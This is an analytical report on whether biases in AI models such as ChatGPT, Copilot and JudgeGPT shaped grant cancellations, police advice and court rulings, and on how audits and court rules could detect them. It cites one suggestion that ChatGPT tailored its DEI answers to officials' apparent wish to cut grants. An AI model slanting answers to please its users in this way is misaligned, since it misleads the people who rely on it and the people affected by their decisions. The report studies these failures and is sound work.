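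NEH staff first rated grants "high", "medium", "low" or "not applicable" for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Justin Fox, a DOGE official, then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to end among those that staff had marked "not applicable". The American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* reports that Fox submitted 1,162 grant descriptions. With each one, Fox asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told ChatGPT to begin with "Yes" or "No" and keep its answer under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted being unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

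ChatGPT's answers linked DEI to a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes and to a project to recover ancient texts attributed to Moses, the latter apparently because its description mentioned Jewish thought. Fox added these answers to the spreadsheets that DOGE used to choose which grants to end. McMahon lists them among the things DOGE used to make that choice, alongside keyword searches, DEI ratings and whether the previous administration had awarded the grant.

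It is much less clear whether the answers changed the outcome for many grants. About 1,477 grants were on the cancellation lists and only about 40 of the previous administration's grants survived, so DOGE cancelled roughly 97 per cent. One NEH official testified that DOGE's aim had widened from DEI to anything that did not fit the new administration's priorities. NEH staff had also rated some of the cancelled grants highly, including one for a book about Black and Indigenous farmers, according to the American Historical Association's *Statement of undisputed material facts* (2026).

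On 1 April the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, asked DOGE to spare projects whose "DEI Rationale" in the spreadsheet showed no DEI component. Fox and a colleague rejected the request. McDonald later testified that some of ChatGPT's rationales were too weak to support a connection to DEI. If DOGE would not spare a grant with a weak rationale, it probably used the rationales more to justify cancellations than to decide them. ChatGPT's answer could have changed the outcome only for a grant that DOGE would otherwise have kept, and DOGE kept very few.

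The instruction was largely at fault. Almost any project about people relates "at all" to diversity, and ChatGPT had no definition to narrow the term. McMahon suggests instead that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to end grants, and produced answers to match. That is possible, but the prompt did not mention cancellation, and its broad wording is enough to explain many of the answers.

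A value bias may also have contributed, though in an unexpected direction. ChatGPT wrote that a project to digitise African-American newspapers "contributes to inclusivity by preserving and sharing underrepresented voices". DOGE treated this apparent praise as a reason to end the grant. A model biased in favour of work about minorities could therefore harm that work if the user wants to cut whatever the model describes favourably. An audit that measured only which groups a model favours would misidentify the groups harmed in such a case.

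An auditor could test for such a bias here, unlike in the Argentine case, because the court record contains the prompt and the grant descriptions. The auditor could change the ancient Jewish texts to Roman ones and see how often the model's answer changed. A change might only reflect what "DEI" usually means, so the auditor would also have to repeat the test with the term defined.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not order it to pay the grants immediately, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. The ruling came more than a year after the cancellations, too late to prevent all of the harm, because some recipients had arranged unpaid leave around their grants.

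### The football match that Copilot invented

In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham, England, agreed to bar fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that West Midlands Police had warned the group of serious disorder and cited the fans' alleged violence at earlier matches. One of those matches, against West Ham, had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the error came from a Google search and denied that the force had used AI. Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that Guildford admitted in January 2026 that the error came from Microsoft's Copilot.

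The invented match was relevant because the group had to judge how dangerous the fans were, but it is doubtful that it changed the result. Guildford called it one element in a document of eight or nine pages, according to The JC's *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban*. Guildford had an obvious interest in playing it down, but the police inspectorate's findings support this account, since the match was only one of eight inaccuracies it found in the advice. The National (2026) lists others, including an exaggerated number of Dutch police at an earlier match in Amsterdam and a claim that fans were linked to the Israeli army.

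The inspectorate also concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's recommendation, as Police Professional's *'Confirmation bias' influenced WMP's recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* reports. If officers were already looking for support for a ban, they would probably have recommended one even without Copilot's claim about the West Ham match. They may also have accepted the claim without checking it because it agreed with what they believed, which would be selective adherence.

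However, taking out only that one match may understate AI's part in the advice. The JC's *West Midlands Police used false information created by AI to justify ban* reports that a committee of MPs found the police had also used AI research to justify the ban. Removing all the AI material might have made more difference.

One invented match is a factual error and can't show whether Copilot has a value bias, but a pattern of such errors could. Suppose that users asked Copilot the same question about Israeli and Dutch clubs with similar records, and it invented violence by Israeli fans in 10 per cent of its answers and by Dutch fans in 2 per cent. The difference between the rates would be evidence of bias.

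### The American tariff formula

The evidence about the tariffs that the United States announced in April 2025 is too weak to answer yes to the first question. Observers worked out a formula that would produce the published rates and found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch treats this as an example of chatbots influencing a government but calls it "admittedly unprovable".

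How strong this evidence is depends on how likely officials were to choose the formula without a chatbot. Suppose there was a 20 per cent chance that they asked one, and a 50 per cent chance that they would use this formula if they did. If officials working alone would have chosen it only 10 per cent of the time, the match raises the chance that they used a chatbot to 56 per cent. If they would have chosen it 40 per cent of the time, the chance rises only to 24 per cent. Simple formulas are the hardest to trace, because people think of them easily and chatbots learn from what people write.

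Even a leaked prompt showing that an official got the formula from a chatbot would not make this a clear case of value bias. The chatbots' answers included warnings that the formula was extremely simplistic and carried many risks, so the official would have ignored part of the advice. The formula also produced high tariffs for some very poor countries that buy little from the United States, but applying it evenly to every country would give that result even without a bias against poor countries.

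### Why a value bias would leave less trace

| Decision | Is use documented? | Did the output bear on the result? | Would the result have differed? | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian fee exemption, 2023 | Yes, quoted in the ruling | Probably not, if the judge had already decided | Almost certainly not | Leading questions, and possibly the wrong law |
| CorMedix opinion (Neals), 2025 | Yes, in the judge's letter | Yes, on the supporting case law | Probably not | Factual errors |
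| Mississippi schools order (Wingate), 2025 | Yes, in the judge's letter | Yes, through the draft | Not according to the judge | Factual errors; nobody has tested for a slant |
| Argentine robbery conviction, 2025 | Yes, but not the tool or the prompt | Unclear | Unclear | Unknown without the prompt |
| Humanities grants, 2025 | Yes, including the prompt | Yes, as one means of selection | Probably for few grants | Mainly the instruction |
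| Ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans, 2025 | Yes, after denials | Yes, as one piece of evidence | Probably not | Factual error |
| US tariffs, 2025 | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

None of these cases shows a model's own value bias changing a result. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the cases came to light in ways that would rarely expose such a bias. A lawyer checked the quotations in the CorMedix opinion. The Argentine judge forgot to delete a sentence, and one of the appeal judges wrote that they would never have discovered the use of AI without that sentence. In the grants case, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more after the court ordered it to complete the record.

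The person responsible for a decision may not know that a model was used either. Neals did not know what the intern was doing. McDonald, whose name was on the letters ending the grants, did not know that DOGE had used ChatGPT. An honest denial from a judge or agency head therefore doesn't rule out that a model was used.

To find a model's value bias that harmed them, a defendant would need the prompt, access to the same version of the model, and a comparison with what the model would have written about somebody else. Checking citations would not reveal the bias.

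Even with all of that, the defendant could usually establish only a probability. Suppose an auditor recovers the prompt from our invented bail case and resubmits it hundreds of times under each name. The model recommends jail 60 per cent of the time under the minority name and 45 per cent under the majority name. If the minority name never makes the model more lenient, it accounts for 15 of every 60 jail recommendations, or a quarter. The model is clearly biased, but there is a 75 per cent chance that it would have recommended jail for this man under the majority name too. He would also have to show that the judge followed the recommendation and would otherwise have released him. If 100 men with the same file came before the court, the model would recommend jail for about 15 of them because of their names, but none of them could prove that his name had made the difference.

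## Looking for a shift across many decisions

A bias that no defendant could prove in a single case might still show up in court statistics. If a model's advice has made judges harsher towards one group, courts should rule against that group more often than they otherwise would. The Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT is the best opportunity so far to look for such a shift among judges.

### What the Pakistani trial measured

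The trial covered 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, in 118 district courts. Mehmood and colleagues gave 1,197 of them JudgeGPT and a course on using it. The course taught judges which tasks suited the tool and how to check its answers, through six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom, with assignments. Another 180 judges got the tool and only a general course on technology and law, and the remaining 182 got the general course alone. When a judge typed a question, JudgeGPT searched its library by keyword and sent the question and the ten best-matching passages to a GPT-4 model.

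The specific course greatly increased judges' use of the tool. Judges who took it logged in about 56 times and sent about 212 prompts, while those who had the tool but took only the general course logged in about 10 times and sent about 25 prompts.

Districts where more judges had the tool resolved more cases. The official records give only yearly totals for each district, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of judges who had received JudgeGPT and its course in March 2024. They estimate that the median district, where that share was about 20 per cent, resolved 1,848 more cases in 2024 than it would have without the tool, a rise of 6.3 per cent. Appeals stayed close to 19 per 1,000 resolved cases, and their fall of less than 1 per cent could be due to chance.

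The 6.3 per cent estimate is less secure than the random assignment of judges suggests. According to *Courts of Tomorrow Experimental Design* (2024), the trial's analysis plan, 979 judges had registered by February 2024. A random draw gave 487 of them the tool first and made the other 492 wait until September. But the draw did not determine how many judges in each district volunteered, and districts with many volunteers may have been getting faster anyway, although Mehmood and colleagues found no significant differences between districts before the trial on the measures they checked. Their summary table also lists a maximum of 48 for the "share" of treated judges, which is impossible for a share, so either the table or some of the data behind the estimate is wrong.

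Even if the estimate is right, neither speed nor the number of appeals would reveal a value bias. A tool can speed up both fair and unfair decisions. If JudgeGPT made judges more favourable to women, more men and fewer women might appeal, which could leave the total unchanged.

### The test for biased language

Mehmood and colleagues also tested whether JudgeGPT changed how judges wrote about women and religion. Pakistan doesn't systematically digitise lower-court judgments, so the researchers used opinions that judges had submitted as coursework. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave 4,252 of these opinions two scores each, from 0 (no bias) to 3 (strong bias). One score measured reasoning against women or support for conservative gender norms, and the other measured appeals to Islamic legal or moral authority beyond what the case required. The researchers instructed the model to cite specific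 language and not to assume bias from the type of case or from routine use of Islamic family law.

The table compares judges who had JudgeGPT and its course with judges who had no access. The intervals come from the published standard errors.

| Score (0 to 3) | Average without JudgeGPT | Change with JudgeGPT and its course | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against women | 0.261 | +0.009 | −0.14 to 0.16 |
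| Pro-Islam | 0.415 | −0.030 | −0.20 to 0.14 |

Neither change is distinguishable from zero, and the same was true of judges who had JudgeGPT with only the general course. (The first change is negative in the appendix on method and positive in the full table of results, but it is tiny either way.) However, the intervals are so wide that language against women could have risen by 60 per cent or fallen by half without the test detecting it. Gender was relevant to only about 39 per cent of the opinions and Islam or Muslim identity to about 32 per cent, so averaging across a judge's opinions would dilute any effect on the relevant cases.

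The groups also differed less in their use of AI than their labels suggest. More than half of the judges without JudgeGPT already used generative AI frequently, and access to JudgeGPT with the specific course raised that share by only about 13 percentage points. Detection software classified 15 per cent of the text in the control group's opinions as AI-generated, and JudgeGPT with its course raised that share by about 8.5 percentage points.

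If JudgeGPT biased only the text it wrote, the test could detect only blatant bias. The smallest difference in the average score that the test could distinguish from chance is about 0.15. To produce that difference, the additional AI-generated text would have to score 0.15 / 0.085, or almost 1.8 points, higher than the text it replaced, on a scale that ends at 3.

The detector may also have made mistakes. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) warns that widely used detectors can misclassify the work of non-native English speakers as AI-generated. Pakistani courts conduct proceedings in English, which is a second language for most judges. False alarms should affect both groups alike, so the 8.5-point difference is more trustworthy than the 15 per cent figure.

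A more basic limitation is that the test measured language, not results. A judge can refuse a woman maintenance in neutral prose, and the ruling would score 0. Editing text was one of the main uses of JudgeGPT, and such editing might improve the score by removing an offensive remark without changing the ruling.

The scale also measures bias in only one direction. Mehmood and colleagues chose the two scores because language models tend to be socially progressive, which might be expected to lower both. But a judge who began to favour women unfairly would score 0 for bias against them, the same as an impartial judge. The custody experiment and several of the forced-choice rankings found that models tended to favour women, and this test would miss that kind of bias. It also did not cover ethnicity or social class.

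Using a model as the scorer adds another uncertainty. GPT-5-mini comes from the same company as the models behind JudgeGPT, and it may score a slant it shares with them as neutral. In a separate test of writing quality, two Pakistani lawyers checked the model's judgements on 90 pairs of opinions. They agreed with it 70.6 per cent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73 per cent). Mehmood and colleagues do not describe a similar check of the bias scores.

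The opinions may not have been typical either. Judges submitted their own work to a course that issued certificates, so they had good reason to leave out anything careless or intemperate. The bias comparison covers 487 judges, fewer than a third of those in the trial.

The results therefore make a very large rise in openly biased language unlikely, but they provide almost no evidence about who won. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out all forms of decision bias, yet their conclusion reports no increased bias in "case outcomes", which they did not test. Data on reversals by higher courts, which might expose some unfair rulings, are not yet available.

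In Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, the law professor John Zeleznikow says that judges clearly handled more cases but that it is "not that clear" whether the quality of justice improved. The researchers have since updated the model and the database. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* notes that GPT-4 predates reasoning models, which write better and make fewer errors. Newer models may also have different biases, so the null result may not apply to them.

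### How large a shift to expect

An investigator who plans to search court records should first work out how large a shift is plausible. It depends on four quantities:

shift = *u* × *d* × *b* × *a*

- *u* is the share of decisions in which somebody uses a model.
- *d* is the share of those decisions that involve substantive delegation.
- *b* is the gap, in percentage points, between how often the model recommends the favourable outcome and how often judges would choose it unaided.
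- *a* is adherence among the decisions that judges delegate.

Suppose that judges use a model in 60 per cent of decisions and delegate substantively in 20 per cent of those. The model recommends release 10 points less often than the judges would choose it for a particular group, and adherence is 0.3, which is within the range of the experiments on people. Then

0.6 × 0.2 × 10 × 0.3 = 0.36

If half of the group would have gone free without the model, 49.64 per cent now do.

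These values are illustrative, and taking them from separate studies can give the wrong answer. Suppose that half of the judges delegate in 40 per cent of the decisions where they use a model, with an adherence of 0.5. The other half never delegate, but would have an adherence of 0.1 if they did. The average delegation rate is still 0.2 and the average adherence is still 0.3, but the true shift is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 × 0.5, or 0.6 points. The shift is larger than the averages imply whenever the judges who delegate most also defer most. An investigator should therefore measure adherence among the decisions that judges actually delegate.

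In the JudgeGPT logs, *d* appears to be similar but *u* much lower. On average, 18 per cent of a judge's conversations involved substantive delegation, including requests to write the reasoning, and in 8 per cent the judge asked what the ruling should be. For the median judge, the figures were 12.5 per cent and just under 1 per cent, so a minority of judges made most of the direct requests for a ruling.

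These are shares of *conversations*, and judges made most of their decisions without consulting JudgeGPT. Active users averaged about 11 conversations a month, and judges in the trial decided about 115 cases a month. Even if every conversation concerned a different case, a judge would use the tool in about 10 per cent of decisions and would delegate something substantive in about two cases a month, or 1.8 per cent of decisions. With the same bias and adherence as before, the shift would be about 0.05 points.

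That estimate could be too low. Judges may have asked ordinary chatbots about other cases, and many of the 115 cases probably ended without a contested decision. Use of JudgeGPT also fell, from 692 active users in March 2025 to 234 of its 1,531 registered users in May 2026. The logs can't show whether the others had stopped using models or switched to a different one.

### How many cases a test would need

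To detect a shift, an investigator compares decisions made with the model available and decisions made without it. The number of cases needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 7.84 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / shift²

Here *p* is the rate of favourable outcomes without the model, and the shift is written as a proportion, so 0.36 percentage points becomes 0.0036. The constant 7.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of finding a real shift, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is none. If *p* is 50 per cent, detecting the illustrative shift requires about 302,000 cases in each group.

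Because the formula squares the shift, an investigator would need far fewer cases by studying only those where the shift is larger. If the investigator could compare only decisions that judges delegate, *u* and *d* would both equal 1, the shift would be 3 points, and about 4,400 cases in each group would be enough.

Rulings by the same judge tend to resemble each other, so 100 cases from one judge provide less information than one case from each of 100 judges. If the investigator assigns whole judges to the two groups, the number of cases must be multiplied by

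1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the number of cases per judge and *r* is the correlation between two rulings by the same judge. With 100 cases per judge and a modest correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 5.95.

| Cases compared | Shift | Cases per group, if independent | Cases per group, with 100 per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions, at the rate of use in the JudgeGPT logs | 0.05 points | About 14 million | About 83 million |
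| All decisions, with the illustrative values | 0.36 points | About 302,000 | About 1.8 million |
| Delegated decisions only | 3 points | About 4,400 | About 26,000 |

Pakistan closed about 5 million cases in 2024, according to official statistics, so no trial there could meet the requirement in the top row. Collecting more cases from each judge doesn't solve the problem, because there are too few judges. At a correlation of 0.05, detecting the illustrative shift would take at least 15,000 judges in each group, however many cases each decided.

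By the same arithmetic, even if the Pakistani trial had recorded the result of every case, it would probably have missed any shift smaller than about 2.5 points with 182 judges in one group and 1,197 in the other. That threshold is seven times the illustrative shift. Adding each judge's earlier rulings to the comparison would help detect smaller shifts, because much of the resemblance between a judge's cases comes from habits the judge had before the tool arrived.

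Testing for a value bias is harder still, because a fall in the release rate of minority defendants might mean only that the model makes judges harsher towards everybody. The investigator has to show that the gap between groups changed, which takes about four times as many cases in total as finding an overall shift of the same size, even when half of the defendants come from each group. The illustrative example would need about 1.2 million cases with the model and as many without it, before allowing for clustering.

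A finding of "no significant change" in a few thousand rulings is therefore almost no evidence against a bias of this size. But a shift this small could still affect many people. In a system that closes 5 million cases a year, 0.36 percentage points is about 18,000 decisions.

### Why a shared bias does not average out

Personal biases partly cancel when many judges decide similar cases. For example, 1,000 judges might each have a bias that typically moves a group's success rate by 5 points, some up and some down. If these biases are independent and have no overall direction, their average will typically be within 5/√1,000, or about 0.16 points, of zero. Individual defendants can still lose because of which judge hears their case, but the group's overall success rate barely changes.

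Suppose all 1,000 judges now use the same model, and its advice moves each judge's decisions by 0.36 points against the group. That is about a fourteenth of a typical judge's own lean, and none of them would notice it. But because every judge moves in the same direction, the average moves by the full 0.36 points, more than twice what is left of the personal leans after averaging. Adding more judges would shrink that remainder without reducing the model's effect.

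A common method of finding unfair judges is to compare each one with their colleagues. This method also misses a shared bias, because if a model shifts every judge's decisions in the same direction, no judge stands out. The statistics may even look better, because judges who follow the same advice will differ less from each other. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) describes the hopes behind China's "smart courts", where AI systems could help judges draft opinions and even suggest sentences. If many judges accept such suggestions, their sentences will become more alike whether or not the suggestions are fair.

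Human biases aren't fully independent either. Judges in one country have often grown up in similar families, attended the same law schools and read the same newspapers, so they may already share a bias that doesn't average out. If they all use the same model, it could correct that bias, reinforce it or replace it with another.

Using several models protects a court from bias only to the extent that the models' biases differ. The seven models that Zhou and Ackerman tested came from several developers, yet all of them ranked saving people in poorer countries highly. If their advice also leaned the same way, ten courts that bought from ten different suppliers might end up with much the same bias.

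### Records that could reveal a shift

Courts and agencies can make a shift easier to find by introducing a tool in stages. If they draw lots for the order, the decisions of those still waiting show what would have happened without the tool. In Pakistan, 487 judges had JudgeGPT from March 2024, while 492 others from the same round of registration waited until September. Comparing these two groups over that half-year is a cleaner way to detect bias than using the final control group of 182 judges, who joined in a later round and may have differed from the earliest volunteers. Researchers would need the result of each case and the sex, religion or ethnicity of the parties, but the official records used in the study contain only totals for each district.

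Without a comparison group, even a large change is hard to interpret. AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (2026) reports that judges in Shenzhen handled 50 per cent more cases in 2025 than in 2024, which the court attributed to its AI system. New staff, simpler cases or pressure to clear a backlog could also have contributed. Any change in how often particular groups won would be hard to interpret for the same reason. It would help to compare Shenzhen with similar cities that adopted such a system later, if their courts had followed similar trends beforehand.

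A change of model offers another test. Suppose a supplier replaces a model that leans six points against a group with one that shows no lean. If the old model was affecting decisions, the group's results should improve from that date in courts that use the product, but not in other courts. This test works even after a roll-out is complete and every judge in the first set of courts uses the tool.

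Staged roll-outs measure the combined effect of all four quantities in the formula, so they need many cases. Linking chat logs to rulings lets the investigator exclude cases where nobody consulted a model. Mehmood and colleagues had both logs and opinions but analysed them separately. Linking the two would require a case number for each conversation and strong protection for the parties' details and the judge's private deliberations.

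Linked records have a separate problem because judges choose which cases to delegate. If they consult the model mainly on hard cases, delegated cases will have different results from other cases even if the model has no influence.

A researcher can get around this by using the randomness in a model's replies. If the researcher resubmits a judge's prompt 100 times to the same version of the model, and it recommends jail 50 times and release 50 times, then the recommendation the judge originally saw was a matter of chance. The researcher can collect many such cases and compare the rulings of judges who saw "jail" with those of judges who saw "release". If adherence is 0.3, the rate of jail will differ by about 30 points. Detecting a difference of that size would take only about 40 cases in each group, before allowing for clustering.

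This method measures only adherence to the advice, so the researcher would also need a matched-pair audit of the same prompts to measure how much the advice depends on the defendant's group. Multiplying the two results gives the expected shift in delegated decisions and requires far fewer cases than a direct search. The method works only if the court keeps the full prompt and access to the exact model. It would also fail if judges kept asking until they got the answer they wanted, because the advice they ended up with would no longer be random.

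When investigators can't see the logs, they can look for machine-written text instead. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) does this with public government documents, using Pangram, the same detector as the Pakistani trial. But detectors make mistakes, and they can't tell whether a writer used a model to do the reasoning or only to correct the grammar. Both problems make the two groups look more alike than they are, so investigators would underestimate the shift.

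Comparisons can also mislead because the people who use AI differ from those who don't. *The New Pro Se* (2026) linked detector results to the progress of US federal civil cases. The share of plaintiffs in these cases without a lawyer has risen from about 11 to 17 per cent since generative AI arrived. The complaints that the detector flagged contained more citations than the others, but courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, a higher rate than for the rest. AI might have made those complaints worse, but people with weak claims may also be more likely to use a chatbot because no lawyer would take their case.

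Many courts already assign cases to judges at random, which removes some of these differences because judges who use models and judges who don't then receive similar cases on average. The judges themselves may still differ. In Pakistan, JudgeGPT and its course raised frequent use of generative AI by about 18 points among judges younger than 43. Among older judges, the increase was about 10 points, which could be due to chance. A simple comparison of users with non-users might therefore largely compare younger judges with older ones.

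Following each judge over time is better. The investigator can compare the gap between minority and majority defendants in a judge's rulings before and after the judge starts using a model. Because cases are assigned at random, a change in the mix of cases is unlikely to explain a change in the gap. Judges who haven't yet started using a model show whether the gap was changing anyway, for example because of a new sentencing law. This design needs a reliable start date for each judge, which is easy to establish for an official tool and almost impossible for a chatbot on a personal phone.

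Some agencies could make an even closer comparison because several people assess the same file. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) did this with scientific papers, using 28,028 reviews of 7,404 submissions to a machine-learning conference. It used a detector to estimate that at least 15.8 per cent of the reviews were written with AI assistance. When a paper had both AI-assisted and human reviews, the AI-assisted ones tended to give higher scores. The study also compared pairs of similar papers in which only one paper had an AI-assisted review, and found that those with the AI-assisted review were accepted more often.

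A grant agency could test for bias in the same way, by checking whether the difference between assisted and unassisted scores depends on the applicant's group. Both assessors read the same application, so differences between applications would cancel out. But assessors who use AI may be more generous or more hurried than their colleagues, which would also affect the difference in scores. The agency could address this by randomly choosing which assessor can use the model for each application.

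## Choosing rules and safeguards

A court can act on any of the four links between a model's bias and a judgment. It can limit what judges ask, test the model, make judges less likely to accept its advice uncritically, or review the results. Most official rules focus on having judges check a model's output, which catches invented precedents much better than value biases.

### What the rules in force require

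The US federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to its judges and staff on 31 July 2025. It has not published the text, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The best public account is a letter to the Senate from the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025). According to the letter, the guidance cautions against delegating core functions such as deciding cases, recommends that users verify everything a model produces, and holds them accountable for it. The guidance also covers confidentiality and security. The letter's summary does not mention bias, so outsiders can't tell whether the guidance does.

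For England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) addresses bias in two short paragraphs. Judges should expect a model's output to reflect biases in its training data and bear in mind the need to correct them. The guidance refers them to the Equal Treatment Bench Book, a handbook on treating people fairly in court. The handbook may help a judge recognise a stereotype, but not a subtle slant in a summary. The guidance is much more specific about confidentiality and invented cases.

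UNESCO's guidelines for courts set out 15 principles and emphasise human oversight and the ability to audit a system, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals*. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* lists fairness among the things they aim to protect. The guidelines are a benchmark for national rules and do not bind any court by themselves.

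Brazil's rules on bias are the most demanding. CNJ's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) requires courts to validate the AI tools that support decisions, and to audit or monitor them, for as long as they are in use. A court that finds discriminatory bias must take corrective measures, which can include suspending the tool. If it can't remove the bias, it must withdraw the tool and report why. The definition of bias covers unfair results whether or not they come from the training data, so it includes biases that nobody chose. But the resolution doesn't set a threshold for how large a bias must be. A large enough audit will find some difference between groups in almost any tool, so a court that read the rule literally might have to withdraw nearly all of its tools.

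The European Union's AI Act classifies some AI systems used in courts as high-risk. According to the *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) from CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, this category covers systems intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The Act requires suppliers to examine these systems' data for bias, build in automatic logs and design the systems for human oversight, including awareness of automation bias. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. A court should confirm which date applies before relying on them.

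The category depends on a system's intended purpose, so it fits a product sold to courts better than a general chatbot. In October 2025, 46 per cent of the 33 European countries that answered a CEPEJ survey confirmed that their courts used generative AI. Of those, 74 per cent mentioned off-the-shelf products such as Copilot or ChatGPT.

| Rule | On value bias | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| US federal interim guidance, 2025 | Not mentioned in the public summary | Delegation, checking, accountability, security |
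| England and Wales guidance, 2025 | Judges should bear it in mind and correct it | Confidentiality, invented cases, personal responsibility |
| UNESCO guidelines, 2025 | Fairness as a general aim | Human oversight, auditability |
| Brazil's Resolution 615, 2025 | Continuous audit or monitoring, and withdrawal if the bias can't be removed | Human review, confidentiality, internal records |
| EU AI Act, high-risk category | Suppliers must examine their data for bias | Risk management, logs, human oversight |

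### Limits on what judges may ask

If judges never ask a model how to rule, its bias on that question can't affect the ruling. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued in October 2026, takes this approach. It bars AI from determining outcomes or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, as Scottish Legal News' *England* reports. Brazil bans tools that rank people by behaviour or social situation to assess whether their claims or testimony are plausible. It also bans tools that rate personal traits to predict crime as part of the reasons for a ruling.

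These limits do not address biases in research and summaries. The English pilots began with tasks the judiciary considered lower-risk, such as summarising, building chronologies and analysing documents, but a summary can still be slanted. The guidance tries to deal with this by requiring judges to read the underlying documents. This does protect against slanted summaries, though a judge who has read everything saves less time by using the summary.

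There is little evidence on whether judges obey such limits. CADE's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use* reports that New York's policy covers personal devices as well as the courts' own, but a court can't easily see how a judge uses a personal phone. Brazil lets judges subscribe to a commercial model if their court doesn't supply one, provided they take training and report their use. This is probably more realistic than a ban, because many Brazilian court staff already used personal accounts. However, training doesn't limit use, and in Pakistan it greatly increased how often judges consulted JudgeGPT.

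A court can also limit the information a model receives, for example by removing names so that they can't affect the output. Some confidentiality rules have this effect by accident, such as the English rule against entering private information into a public chatbot. However, a street, a school or a first language can reveal a person's group even when the name is missing.

### Tests of the tool itself

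A matched-pair audit is the most direct way to detect a value bias in advice. It will miss a bias linked to an attribute the auditors didn't think to change, a bias in a task they didn't test, and any new bias in the next version of the model.

The Stanford assistant for debt cases passed such an audit. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues ran each of 155 case files eight times, varying the names to suggest four racial groups and two sexes. The assistant's accuracy differed by less than 0.8 percentage points between any two groups, and the test was large enough to rule out average differences of more than two percentage points. They did not test whether addresses or spending patterns could introduce a bias.

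Equal accuracy also does not guarantee equal treatment. An assistant could be right 90 per cent of the time for each of two groups, yet make most of its mistakes in the creditor's favour for one group and in the debtor's favour for the other. An audit should therefore report which side the errors favour as well as how many there are.

### Who decides what counts as neutral

US government agencies, though not the courts, must follow special rules when they buy language models. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the models to be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and to be neutral, nonpartisan tools. A December 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put these principles into contracts. Agencies must also obtain basic documents about each model and give users a way to report outputs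 that break the rules.

The order specifically bans developers from *intentionally* encoding partisan judgments. Value biases can arise unintentionally, so a supplier could obey that ban and still sell a strongly biased model.

The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "dogmas" that models must not favour. Its supporters can point to the case it cites of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, which was plainly inaccurate. Critics object that a government takes a political position when it calls one side's ideas dogma, and that suppliers may adjust their models to suit whoever is in office. The main question is whether anyone can define neutrality without settling disputed political questions.

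Symmetrical tests avoid some of this dispute because they compare how a model treats two sides, without listing forbidden ideas. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair written from opposing political positions. A language model judged whether the two replies were equally helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 per cent for even-handedness, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. But someone still has to decide which requests are equivalent, and Anthropic used one of its own models as the judge.

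OpenAI's October 2025 test used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The company reported about 30 per cent less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT replies showed any sign of political bias. But most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, so that share would be small even if the model often showed bias when politics came up.

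Both companies have since released newer models, so a buyer needs results for the exact version on offer. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how a model would handle bail decisions, since these tests cover political discussion and not case files.

### Measures against uncritical acceptance

The position statement quoted in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) now requires every AI output in English judicial work to be "reviewed, verified and approved" by the responsible judge. This review should catch a false quotation but not a one-sided selection of true facts.

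AlgorithmWatch found the same weakness in guidance for officials. The British government's AI Playbook requires "meaningful human control", but assumes that a reviewer can identify what the AI contributed. Switzerland's centre for AI competence requires officials to be able to justify any decision based on a generative tool. That rule is better, but a justification may not reveal what influenced the decision. In the war-crimes experiment, judges justified their decisions well even though sympathy had influenced them.

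More specific habits may help. One is to decide before consulting the model, although this gave little lasting protection in the Spanish experiment. Its main value is that it creates a record. Suppose judges write down a provisional decision in 500 minority and 500 majority bail files before they see the model's advice. They then make these changes:

| Group | Release to jail | Jail to release | Net change towards jail |
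|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, 500 files | 30 | 10 | +4.0 points |
| Majority, 500 files | 12 | 14 | −0.4 points |

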